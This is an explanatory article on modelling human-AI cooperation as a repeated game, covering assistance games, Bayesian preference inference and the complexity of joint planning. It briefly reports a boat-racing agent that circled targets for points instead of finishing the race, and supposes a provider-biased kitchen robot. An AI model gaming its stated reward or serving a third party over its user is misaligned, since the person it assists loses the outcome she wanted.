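# Human-AI cooperation as a repeated two-player game

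## What makes a human and an AI agent two players in a repeated game?

Researchers who study human-AI cooperation often model a human and an AI agent as two players in a game that runs over many rounds. Many papers call the agent the robot or the assistant. A round is one exchange in which each player has a chance to act. In the central case, called an assistance game, both players earn the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. Only the human knows what that is, so the agent has to learn it from her behavior. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed this game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting an autonomous system to pursue what people want.

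### One dinner in three rounds

A person is cooking at home with help from an agent, in this case a kitchen robot. She wants either soup or salad and has not told the agent which. In round one, she takes an onion off the shelf, and the agent puts a pot of water on the stove. In round two, she peels a carrot, and the agent stirs stock into the water. In round three, she tips the vegetables into the pot, and the agent turns down the heat. She did want soup, so all three of the agent's moves helped. If she had wanted salad, the stock would have been wasted.

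Scoring the agent's moves turns this into a game. A move earns one point if it suits the dish the human wants and loses one point if it suits the other dish, while doing nothing earns zero. Both players receive the same points as their reward.

A player's actions are the things that player can do. The state is the situation both players can see, such as the onion on the counter and the pot on the stove. It doesn't include the human's wish, which theorists write as θ, the preference parameter. In this kitchen, θ has only two values, soup and salad. A policy is a rule that maps what a player knows to an action. The agent's policy might be "Stand by until she has fetched something, then start on whichever dish looks more likely," and the human's might be "Fetch an onion if I want soup and a lettuce if I want salad." Together, the two make a joint policy.

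Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow more elaborate policies, which can depend on every past state and every past action of both players. The human's policy also depends on θ. Neither policy takes past rewards as an input, so the agent earns points without seeing them. If it could see them, a single point after round one would reveal whether the human wanted soup or salad, and the agent would have nothing left to infer.

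Later points usually count for less. They are weighted by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so a point in round two counts γ and a point in round three counts γ². With γ = 0.9, the dinner is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 points to each player. If the agent had stood by in round one, the dinner would have been worth 1.71. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a second interpretation of γ, in which all points count equally but the game stops after each round with probability 1 − γ. The expected total is the same, and γ = 0.9 then describes a game that lasts ten rounds on average.

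A player's best response is the policy that earns the most given the other player's policy. If the human fetches an onion exactly when she wants soup, the agent's best response is to start making soup when it sees an onion and salad when it doesn't. When each player's policy is a best response to the other's, the two policies are in equilibrium, and neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

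An equilibrium can be bad even when both players want the same thing. Suppose that in this toy game the agent stands by whatever the human does, and the human fetches an onion whether she wants soup or salad. She gains nothing by switching to lettuce, because the choice of ingredient earns no points itself and the agent would stand by anyway. The agent gains nothing by acting, because the onion tells it nothing about which dish she wants and a guess earns zero on average. They therefore earn zero, while a pair that used the onion as a signal would earn 2.71. Sharing a reward removes the conflict between the players, but they still have to find a good pair of policies.

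A high score does not prove that two players are working together. In some layouts of Overcooked, a video game about making and serving soup, one player can do the whole job while the other idles. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) counted how often one player's action in the game set up something that the other then used. They found few such cases, even with agents that earlier researchers had called cooperative because of their scores.

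### Updating a belief with Bayes' rule

The agent did not know that the human wanted soup when it put the water on. It had a belief, a probability for each possible value of θ, which it updated by Bayes' rule when she acted.

Say the two dishes are equally likely before dinner starts, so the prior is 0.5 for each. The agent also needs a human model, an assumption about how a person with a given preference would act. Let a person who wants soup take the onion with probability 0.8, and a person who wants salad take it with probability 0.3. (Some people like onion in a salad.)

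She takes the onion. That could have come about in two ways. She wanted soup and took it, with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, or she wanted salad and took it, with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The two add up to 0.55, the overall probability of seeing her take an onion. Bayes' rule divides each by that total:

P(soup | onion) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 8/11 ≈ 0.73

P(salad | onion) = 0.15 / 0.55 = 3/11 ≈ 0.27

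Leaving the onion on the shelf would also have been evidence. The same calculation with 0.2 and 0.7 in place of 0.8 and 0.3 lowers the probability of soup to about 0.22. If both kinds of cook had a 0.8 probability of taking the onion, the belief would not change, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters.

In round two, the agent uses 0.73 as its prior when it updates on the carrot. If the same two probabilities apply, its belief in soup rises to 64/73, or about 0.88, and a third action of the same kind would bring it to 0.95. This calculation assumes that the actions are independent given θ and the state. If a cook always follows an onion with a carrot out of habit, the two actions provide only one piece of evidence, but the agent would count them as two.

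The agent then uses this belief to choose an action. If the probability of soup is 8/11, putting the water on gains an average of 8/11 − 3/11 = 5/11 of a point in that round, which is better than doing nothing. If a wrong move lost three points instead of one, the average would be 8/11 − 9/11, slightly below zero, and the agent would do better to wait until the carrot.

### Planning with part of the state hidden

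Bayes' rule produces beliefs. To turn them into a plan, researchers use a model from operations research called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It extends the simpler Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. The decision-maker in an MDP always sees which state it is in, whereas in a POMDP it has to act on observations whose probabilities depend on the true state.

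Kaelbling and colleagues introduce the idea with a robot that has a map of an office building but cannot always tell one junction from another. They also work through a smaller case, a row of four squares with the goal on the third. The robot is equally likely to start on any of the other three squares, which look alike. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, though a wall at either end of the row can stop it. If it does not see the goal after one step, it assigns a probability of 0.10 to the first square and 0.45 each to the second and fourth. If it still does not see the goal after another step, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot can thus infer from its moves and the absence of the goal that it is probably on the fourth square.

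A properly computed belief is also all the memory the robot needs. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that no further detail about past moves and observations would help it earn more reward, so its policy can take the belief as input instead of an ever longer history. The most likely state alone is not enough. In the kitchen with the three-point penalty, soup was the likelier dish, but the agent was still right to wait. POMDPs also don't separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, and most actions do some of both. Stopping to ask for directions takes time, and a robot that walks into a dead end learns that the route is blocked.

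The kitchen is also a POMDP from the agent's point of view. The agent can see the pots and vegetables but not θ, which stays fixed during dinner, and the human's actions are evidence about θ. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.3 play the same role as the sensor's error rates in the lost robot example. But unlike a corridor, a person who knows that the agent is watching her may behave differently, and then 0.8 and 0.3 are the wrong numbers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which sets its assistance game in a block-building task, notes that such games are distinctive because the agent's belief update depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action the agent sees.

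### From part of the environment to a player

The earlier of the two founding models, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), leaves out that difficulty by assuming a human who is oblivious to the agent's presence and beliefs. In its hidden-goal MDP, each episode begins with a goal drawn at random from a finite list, such as dishes to cook or folders to reach, and the goal stays fixed until the episode ends. The human and the agent take turns, and the agent may pass. The model takes the human's policy as given. This policy specifies the probability of each action for each state and goal, and it need not be a good one.

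For the agent, the human is part of the environment, like the doors and shelves. She can react to the agent's past actions through their effects on the state, such as an open door, but she cannot choose an action because of what the agent will conclude from it.

The agent multiplies its old probability for each goal by the probability of the observed action under that goal, and rescales, exactly as with the onion. To choose its own action, the method that Fern and colleagues mostly use works out how good each action would be if the agent knew the goal for certain, once for every goal, and then averages the answers with the belief as weights:

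value of action a = Σ P(g) × Q_g(s, a), summed over all goals g

Here Q_g(s, a) stands for how well things go from state s if the agent takes action a and the goal is g. The method is an approximation because exact solutions are generally out of reach. The problem is PSPACE-complete (roughly, in a class of problems with no known fast method) even when every move has only one possible outcome. The method treats all doubt about the goal as if it would vanish after one step, so the value it assigns to an action doesn't include any benefit from reducing that doubt. When several goals are about equally likely, the agent often passes.

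The shortcut did well in tests with twelve computer science graduate students. In a kitchen game with eight recipes and ingredients behind shelf doors, a perfect player working alone would have needed 3,188 actions over all the trials. With the agent's help, the students took 1,175, an average saving of about 64 percent per trial. A version that waited to help until one dish was by far the most likely saved 54 percent. In a second game, the agent opened doors for a player crossing a grid to fetch something, and the two versions saved 55 and 51 percent. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 percent, and an agent that knew the goal would have saved 78 percent.

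These savings may well understate how much the agent helps, because they are measured against perfect unaided play, and real people do not play perfectly. But the games also suited the method, because the agent had the full list of goals in advance and the tasks were easy enough that people's moves made their goals fairly clear.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the human as a player instead of as part of the environment. In their terms, the result is a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs, and a hidden goal is the special case in which θ picks out a goal state. This gives the human a reason to teach. The person in the 2014 model just cooks, while the person in the 2016 model may reach for the onion before the carrot because the onion is the clearer hint, even if this takes her a little longer.

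"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" builds on inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour by assuming the behaviour is optimal or close to it. The paper identifies two problems with using these methods for alignment. The first is that an agent that adopts the inferred reward as its own could watch a person in the morning, infer that she wants coffee, and try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the human's reward the agent's objective, so that observing her changes only what the agent knows about that reward. The second, more serious problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if she were alone, which rules out deliberate teaching. Making coffee efficiently while the agent watches is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. It would be better to show the agent where the spare supplies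 are and what to do about a pot left on the heating plate, and to let it ask about the buttons and try for itself.

### Three kinds of repetition

"Repeated" can mean three things in this literature, and a result about one of them does not automatically hold for the others.

The dinner was one long game with a fixed θ. Each round was a move in that game, and as evidence accumulated, the agent's belief that the person wanted soup rose from 0.5 to 0.73 to 0.88. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model repetition this way. The approach suits a single task with many steps, as well as lasting tastes, such as how much salt someone likes or how tidy she wants the kitchen. It fits poorly when a person changes her mind halfway, because the agent keeps counting the old evidence.

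If she cooks every evening and wants something different each time, the same short game is replayed with a new θ, and each round is a whole dinner. If her wishes on different days are unrelated, the onion she takes on Monday is no evidence about what she wants on Tuesday, and the agent's belief goes back to 0.5 each evening. The agent can still carry over knowledge of her policy, for instance that when she takes an onion she nearly always means soup. This set-up suits a stream of separate requests and the study of how two players settle on a common code. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which each round has one move by the human and one reply by the agent, and in which, unlike in the 2016 model, the agent sees the reward afterwards.

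Fern and colleagues' work has some of both. Their agent gathers evidence about one goal within an episode. It resets its belief about the goal when the next episode starts, but it can keep what it has learned about how this person tends to act.

The oldest sense comes from game theory. In a repeated payoff matrix, both players choose from the same short menu every round, and a table gives each player's reward for every combination of choices. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the plain version, both players can read the table, so there are no hidden preferences to discover. History matters because either player can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds by returning or withholding a favour. This is the right tool for studying conflicts of interest and whether the prospect of future rounds can stop two self-interested players from cheating. It does not suit the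 kitchen example, where neither player has a motive to cheat and the only difficulty is that one does not know what the other wants.

### How the game differs from hiring an employee

Economists have long modeled one party acting for another as the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent, such as an employee, to do some work. The employee has her own desires and usually knows things the employer does not, such as what the job really costs or how hard she has worked. The employer's main tool is a contract that ties her pay to results, so that her interests line up with his. Occasionally they line up perfectly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a standard case in which the employee buys the project for a lump sum and keeps whatever it brings in. That works if she knows the costs, can afford the price and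 does not mind the risk. More often, the employer has to give her a share of the value to get her to produce more of it.

The two founding models of assistance need none of this, because the AI player has no desires of its own that incentives would have to offset. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute AI misalignment entirely to missing information, since people who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. In the kitchen example, the person in charge holds the private information and would gladly share it if that were easy, whereas in the employment example the worker typically holds it.

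Real AI systems may not fit this picture. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield grant that the design of an AI agent is cooperative in principle, but note that the agent pursues its stated reward, which may differ from what the human had in mind. For example, OpenAI trained a learning system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with points. The system found that it could score well by circling around the targets, and it never finished the race. When the stated reward differs from what the human wants, the human and the agent pursue different goals, at the other's expense if necessary, and the strategic problem that the economists study returns. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such differences as routine and largely unavoidable. An assistance game helps by not committing the agent to one stated reward, but its designers still have to specify which values θ could take. If they leave out what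 the human really wants, the agent will end up serving some other goal.

*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) distinguishes coordination from cooperation. Drivers coordinate when they settle which side of the road to use, and cooperate when they keep to it even though crossing over would get them past the traffic. An assistance game assumes cooperation and studies coordination. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen are more cautious about that assumption. They compare an AI agent to the economist's self-interested actor, except that its makers can program or train its interests, and they add that how AI agents respond to incentives is less clear than it is for human workers. They also consider a third party, the company that provides the agent. A grocery chain's kitchen robot might favor recipes that need more shopping, and then the human and the robot would no longer have the same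 reward.

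## What does the best pair of policies look like?

The human and the agent earn the same reward, so the best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward. Most two-player games have no single ranking of policy pairs, because a pair that suits one player may not suit the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the assistance game precisely enough to work out the best pair in small cases. In their example, the human sometimes gives up a little reward so that the agent will learn what she wants.

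### The definition, item by item

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, or CIRL game, has these parts:

- S, the set of world states, which both players see.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the agent.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability that state s′ comes next if the players take these actions in state s.
- Θ, the set of possible preference parameters. Only the human sees the actual one, θ, and it never changes.
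- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward that both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and preference parameter, which both players know.
- γ, the discount factor.

The game opens with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. In each round, both players look at the state and choose their actions at the same time. Each then sees what the other did, and T produces the next state. The best joint policy maximises

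E[ Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^R; θ) ], summed over all rounds t

where the average E runs over the chance events in the game and over every θ the human might have turned out to have. A pair of policies that works perfectly for people who want soup and fails for people who want salad therefore gets credit only for the soup.

This formula includes no reward for the human's teaching or the agent's learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human still has a reason to teach and the agent to learn, since an agent that knows more about θ gets more reward for both of them.

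The shared prior P₀ is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it means the human knows what the agent believes at the start. If she also knows how the agent interprets her actions, she can work out what it will believe after each one, which she needs to do to teach it.

### Why planning for two is hard

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could have treated their game as a decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP), the general model of several players who share a reward but each receive their own observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best joint policy in a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, even with only two players. This makes it one of the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every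 case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. In contrast, ordinary MDPs have polynomial-time solutions, and exact methods for POMDPs with a limited number of rounds take exponential time.

The best pair of policies is hard to find because there are so many possible policies. Suppose that each player receives one of two observations in every round and has two possible actions. By round ten, a player may have seen any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of observations, and a policy must specify an action for each. That makes 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for round ten alone, a number with 309 digits. A single decision-maker can avoid this problem by summarizing the history as a belief about the state. Two players with private observations generally can't, because each player's best action depends on what the other has seen.

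Bernstein and colleagues proved the result with a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares on a large grid and reveals the position of one to each player. Each player then names a type of tile for their square. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, or if their squares are neighbours and the tiles they name may not lie side by side. Since neither player knows where the other's square is, they can be sure to avoid the penalty only if both policies contain the same valid tiling of the whole grid. The players receive the positions one binary digit at a time, so a grid with about a million squares along each side takes only 80 steps. A short game can therefore encode a very large puzzle, and deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution was already known to be NEXP-complete.

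### A coordinator who sees what both players see

An assistance game is easier because both players see the state and each other's actions, and the only private information is θ, which the human knows. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, developed a method that uses shared information by imagining a coordinator who sees only what all the players see. The coordinator gives each player a prescription, a rule that turns the player's private information into an action, because the right action may depend on information the coordinator can't see.

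In their smallest example, two players both see a shared bit, and each also sees a private bit and chooses between two actions. A player's strategy must name an action for each of the four combinations of bits, which gives 2⁴ = 16 strategies per player and 16 × 16 = 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator knows the shared bit, so it can treat its two values as separate problems. In each problem, a prescription only has to name an action for each value of the private bit. Each player has four possible prescriptions, which gives 16 pairs per problem and 32 checks in total instead of 256.

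The players don't need an actual coordinator. The coordinator uses only shared information, so each player can work out alone which prescription it would issue. Nayyar and colleagues show that every pair of strategies in the original problem corresponds to a coordinator's strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this method to their game. In each round, the coordinator chooses an action for the agent and a rule for the human, such as "Onion if θ is soup, lettuce if θ is salad." The coordinator then sees what the human does and updates its belief about θ. This is a POMDP with one decision-maker. Its hidden state is the world state together with θ, so there are |S| · |Θ| possible hidden states, or 200 for a kitchen with 100 arrangements and two dishes. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each player's history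 of observations, which grows longer every round.

The coordinator knows exactly what the agent knows, so they have the same belief about θ. Since a POMDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the belief, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a CIRL game has an optimal pair of policies in which the agent's action depends only on the current state and its belief, and the human's action depends only on those and θ.

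*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives the equivalent result for a game in which the human moves first in each round. Her policy depends on θ, the state and the agent's belief, while the agent's policy depends on the state, her latest action and the belief after that action. Because that belief depends on her whole policy, the result establishes what information an optimal pair needs but not which code the two should use.

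### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through an example they call apprenticeship learning. It has a learning phase, in which the human can give the agent one demonstration, followed by a deployment phase, in which only the agent acts.

A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and all values are equally likely in advance. She goes first and can make (0,2), (1,1) or (2,0), where the first number counts paperclips and the second counts staples. The agent then makes (0,90), (50,50) or (90,0), so it produces 100 items if it splits its work between the two kinds but only 90 if it makes one kind. Both players receive the value of everything made, with no discounting.

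**The agent's choice.** Let m be the mean of the agent's belief about θ. The reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, which is linear in θ, so its average over the belief is mp + (1 − m)q. The agent therefore needs only m to compare its options:

- (0,90) is worth 90(1 − m) on average.
- (50,50) is worth 50, whatever m is.
- (90,0) is worth 90m.

The agent should make only staples if m is below 4/9, only paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the deployment phase generally, the best policy is the one that would be best if θ were certain to equal its mean. This result depends on the agent having nothing more to learn. If the human were still there to react to the agent's choices, an action could also be worth taking for the information it brought.

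An **expert demonstration** is human behaviour that is best for the task at hand and ignores what the agent will learn from it. Here, the human makes two of whichever item she values more, which means staples (0,2) if θ is below 0.5 and paperclips (2,0) if it is above. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. An agent that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. After two paperclips it makes 90 paperclips, and after one of each it makes 50 of each.

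Suppose θ is 0.49. She likes the two items almost equally, so she does best if the agent makes 50 of each. If she gives an expert demonstration, she makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The agent then makes 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1, and the agent makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 from the agent's work.

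In this case the agent becomes certain that θ is 0.5 when it is really 0.49, but it still acts well.

**The interval.** The same comparison shows when (1,1) is worth choosing. Below the middle of the range, the alternative is two staples from her and 90 from the agent, worth 92(1 − θ) together. Making one of each leads to a total of 51, so it is better when

51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

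Above the middle, the alternative is 92 paperclips, and she should make one of each when

51 > 92θ, which means θ < 51/92 ≈ 0.554.

So she makes one of each for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, and two of her favourite item otherwise. This interval is slightly narrower than the range from 4/9 to 5/9 in which she would like the agent to make 50 of each. Near the edges of the wider range, the agent's improvement is too small to make up for what she gives up by making one of each.

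If the agent now learns that she behaves this way, it has no reason to change its policy. When she makes two staples, the agent infers that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, and its best reply is still to make 90 staples. When she makes one of each, its belief is centred on 0.5, and its best reply is still to make 50 of each. Each policy is a best response to the other, and the pair is also the best one available. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that a human may do best to teach the agent rather than give an expert demonstration, even when the agent expects an expert demonstration.

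Averaged over all values of θ, expert demonstrations earn a total of 69, and the best pair earns about 69.27, an increase of 0.4 percent. The totals differ only inside the interval, where the gain from teaching rises from 0 at either edge to nearly 5 close to the middle. On a graph, this gain forms a triangle with base 10/92 and height 5, so its average over all values of θ is ½ × 10/92 × 5 = 25/92, or about 0.27. Within the interval, the average gain is 2.5 points, or about 5 percent.

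| How the pair behaves | Average total |
|---|---|
| The agent ignores her and makes 50 of each | 51.50 |
| She makes (1,1) whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3 | 68.11 |
| She gives an expert demonstration | 69.00 |
| She makes (1,1) between 41/92 and 51/92 | 69.27 |
| The agent knows θ from the start | 69.28 |

Most of the benefit comes from the agent responding to the human's choice. Teaching adds little on average, because for most values of θ the expert demonstration already leads the agent to the best option. But it captures nearly all of the remaining benefit, so her single choice among three options works almost as well as telling the agent θ outright. Too much teaching can make the pair do worse than with plain expert demonstrations. If she divides the range of θ into equal thirds, the agent makes 50 of each item for many people who would have preferred 90 of one.

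These sizes are specific to this toy problem. With other production figures, the interval could be wide or absent, so the example shows that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal but is little evidence of how often they are.

### Demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a larger problem, with simulated humans. The human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the agent steers it for the second half, starting from a random square. The value of a square depends on how close it is to a few fixed points, and θ contains a weight between −1 and 1 for each point. Both players know where the points are, but only the human knows the weights.

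The agent inferred the weights with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes the demonstrator is trying to earn reward but does not always succeed. One simulated human gave expert demonstrations. The other used an approximation to the best response, because computing the exact one would have been too slow. It chose the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

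Here φ(τ) lists the total time the path τ spends near each fixed point, and φ(τ)ᵀθ is the reward collected along the path. The list φ_θ is the average, over many paths, that the agent would expect from a person with preferences θ. The number η sets how much reward the human will give up to make her single path resemble that average.

The expert and the teaching human take different paths. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the map has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the agent learns where the maximum is and little else. The teaching human visits both, and the agent's estimate of the map is much closer to the truth.

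Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 random sets of weights and ran both kinds of human on each, once with three fixed points and once with ten. The main measure was regret, the reward the agent missed by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. They also measured how far the estimated weights were from the true weights, and how far the resulting behaviour was from the behaviour the true weights would produce. The teaching human did better on all three measures (p < 0.0001). On the two measures of accuracy, her advantage was larger with three points than with ten, which they take as a sign that three weights are easier to teach.

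This is good evidence that agents of this kind learn more from a path chosen to inform them. It is weaker evidence about the total return, because the regret measure evaluates the agent's policy but leaves out the reward the human gave up while teaching. Since both humans were simulated by programs, the experiment could not test whether people would choose such paths.

A follow-up experiment varied how competent the agent expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. An agent that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. One that expects perfection predicts the same path for many different sets of weights, so the human can't show it which set is hers. If the agent expects some error, she has more ways to signal her weights.

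### A faster way to find the best pair

Using a coordinator makes the problem smaller, but the coordinator still has a very large number of actions. In every round it has to choose an action for the AI and a rule that gives the human an action for each possible recipe. There are |A^H| raised to the power |Θ| such rules. If each player has three actions and there are two possible recipes, the coordinator has 3² × 3 = 27 options per round. With six recipes it has 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187.

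Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the human's rules. Planning methods for POMDPs usually work backwards from the last round. At each step they consider a plan σ for the agent, which names an action now and says how to continue after each thing the human might do. By then they have already computed what every continuation is worth for each state and each θ. The human knows both the state and θ, so if the plan is fixed, her best action can be looked up directly. The value of the plan is then

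V_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over a^H of Σ T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) · V_σ(a^H)(s′, θ), summed over s′

where σ(a^H) is the agent's continuation after she does a^H. This is a Bellman update, the step that computes the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. The new part is the maximum over her actions.

The shortcut still finds the optimal joint policy because the two players share a reward. The human's best reply to the agent's plan is also the best reply for the pair, so the planner can ignore her other replies. It then chooses only among the agent's actions, three options instead of 2,187 in the six-recipe case, which reduces the computation in each planning step by a factor of |A^H| to the power |Θ|.

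Malik and colleagues timed the standard method and their own on a cooking game where the players add ingredients and earn a reward of 1 if they complete the dish the human wants. With two ingredients and two recipes, the standard method took 4.4 seconds and theirs took 0.07. With three recipes, the times were 395 and 0.11 seconds. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine, while theirs solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Extra ingredients were harder for both methods than extra recipes. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while theirs took five seconds.

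The same change also improved approximate planning methods, and one of the games they solved had about 10¹⁰ states. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that even this game is far simpler than ordinary life.

**Waiting as a signal.** Solving larger games made it possible to see what the best pairs of policies do. In one game, a sandwich takes one meat and two bread, and a soup takes one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The agent starts with the meat, which both dishes need. The human then adds a tomato if she wants soup, or signals that she wants a sandwich by doing nothing.

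Doing nothing would be a poor choice for someone cooking alone. But the agent knows that the human would have reached for a tomato if she had wanted soup, so it can conclude that she wants a sandwich. The pause also does little harm, because the sandwich needs one ingredient fewer than the soup and the pair can still finish it in two steps.

Malik and colleagues compared this with a human who picks at random among the ingredients that suit her dish, as if the agent were not learning from her. She might add bread for either dish. If she does, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.4 for soup and 0.6 for a sandwich, so the agent can do little better than guess. Such pairs failed to make the right dish up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes, while the optimal pair always succeeded.

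The original reduction finds the agent's best policy only if the human always picks her best action. The new update can drop that assumption by replacing the maximum over her actions with an average weighted by how likely she is to take each one. It requires only that these probabilities depend on how good each action is, given how the agent will respond. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's expected return and a larger β means fewer mistakes.

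A pedagogic human chooses her actions partly to teach the agent. In simulations with three ingredients and four recipes, averaged over four agents each trained to expect a different kind of human, she got the right dish 94 percent of the time when she made no mistakes and 91 percent when she did. A human who ignored the agent's learning got it 70 percent of the time without mistakes and 41 percent with them. The agent's expectations mattered much less. Across all the humans, three of the agents succeeded about 76 or 77 percent of the time and the fourth 66 percent. In this game at least, most of the benefit came from the human's teaching, though pragmatic agents, which expect to be taught, can infer more from some actions.

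In a pilot, Malik and colleagues also asked twelve people to play a computer version of the cooking game with two steps and three ingredients. Each person played four games with an agent trained to expect teaching and four with an agent trained to expect expert demonstrations. The number of recipes ranged from two to five. Overall, the agent that expected teaching was only marginally better at getting the dish right (p = 0.08). It was clearly better with five recipes and about the same with fewer. Ten of the twelve people preferred it, including one who felt more "understood."

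Many participants reported behaving much the same way with both agents. One said she always picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. This suggests that some people teach without being asked. But each person played only one game per agent at each number of recipes, ten of the twelve had a technical background, and the games were very short. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary. They had also told the participants which agent was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer," so the players did not have to find out what kind of partner they had.

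### What the two players must agree on beforehand

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair of policies as the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. They distinguish computing this pair from solving the game, because a real agent cannot be sure which policy the person is following.

Suppose the players in the office-supplies example use a reversed code, in which two staples mean "I want paperclips" and two paperclips mean "I want staples." They earn 68.28 on average, only about one point less than with the best pair of policies. Like the idle kitchen pair, this pair is also an equilibrium. The human would lose by switching to the natural code alone, because her own two items count for little next to the agent's 90. The agent would also lose by switching alone. Nayyar and colleagues warn that improving one player's policy at a time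 can end at such a pair.

A mismatch lowers earnings far more than a poor code does. If the human follows the best policy while the agent uses the reversed code, they earn about 24.8 on average, compared with 51.5 if the agent ignored her. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, found the same weakness in a related game in which the human is still learning what she likes. Pairs that treat her actions purely as messages can learn as well as possible in that game, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the agent decodes the messages differently from how she encodes them.

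People probably wouldn't choose the reversed code for office supplies. The pause that means "sandwich" is a more realistic worry. The pause works only if the human knows that the agent will read it as a signal, and the agent knows that she knows. If the agent took the pause for hesitation, it would learn nothing from it, and the human would have wasted a move.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both players to follow an agreed policy is infeasible in reality, but they think the optimal pair of policies could help train people to be better teachers. They left open how two independent players could reach policies that are best responses to each other. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have since given learning rules for a repeated version of the game, with a guarantee set at 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best joint policy earns.

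## How does the agent infer preferences from what the human does?

To update its belief with Bayes' rule, the kitchen agent needed the probability that a soup cook takes the onion (0.8) and the probability that a salad cook does (0.3). Both came from its human model. Most researchers build human models with the same simple formula, which doesn't specify what the person considers when she compares her options. How much the agent can learn from a single action depends heavily on what she considers.

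### Better actions are more likely

In the usual model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ)), summed over all actions a′

This is the full formula for the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality, from the cooking simulations. Q is again the action's expected return, and β is the rationality parameter.

At β = 0, she picks every action with equal probability whatever she wants, so the agent can't learn her preferences from her behavior. As β goes to infinity, she takes only the best action, choosing at random if several tie. In between, she makes mistakes, but she makes serious ones less often than minor ones.

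With only two options, the odds of choosing one over the other are exp(β × the difference in value). If β = 1, the kitchen numbers imply that taking the onion is worth 1.39 points more than leaving it to someone who wants soup, and 0.85 points less to someone who wants salad. Changing β while keeping those values gives:

| β | Soup cook takes the onion | Salad cook takes the onion | Belief in soup after the onion |
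|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| infinity | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that assumes too high a β infers more from the human's actions than they justify, and one that assumes too low a β learns more slowly than it could.

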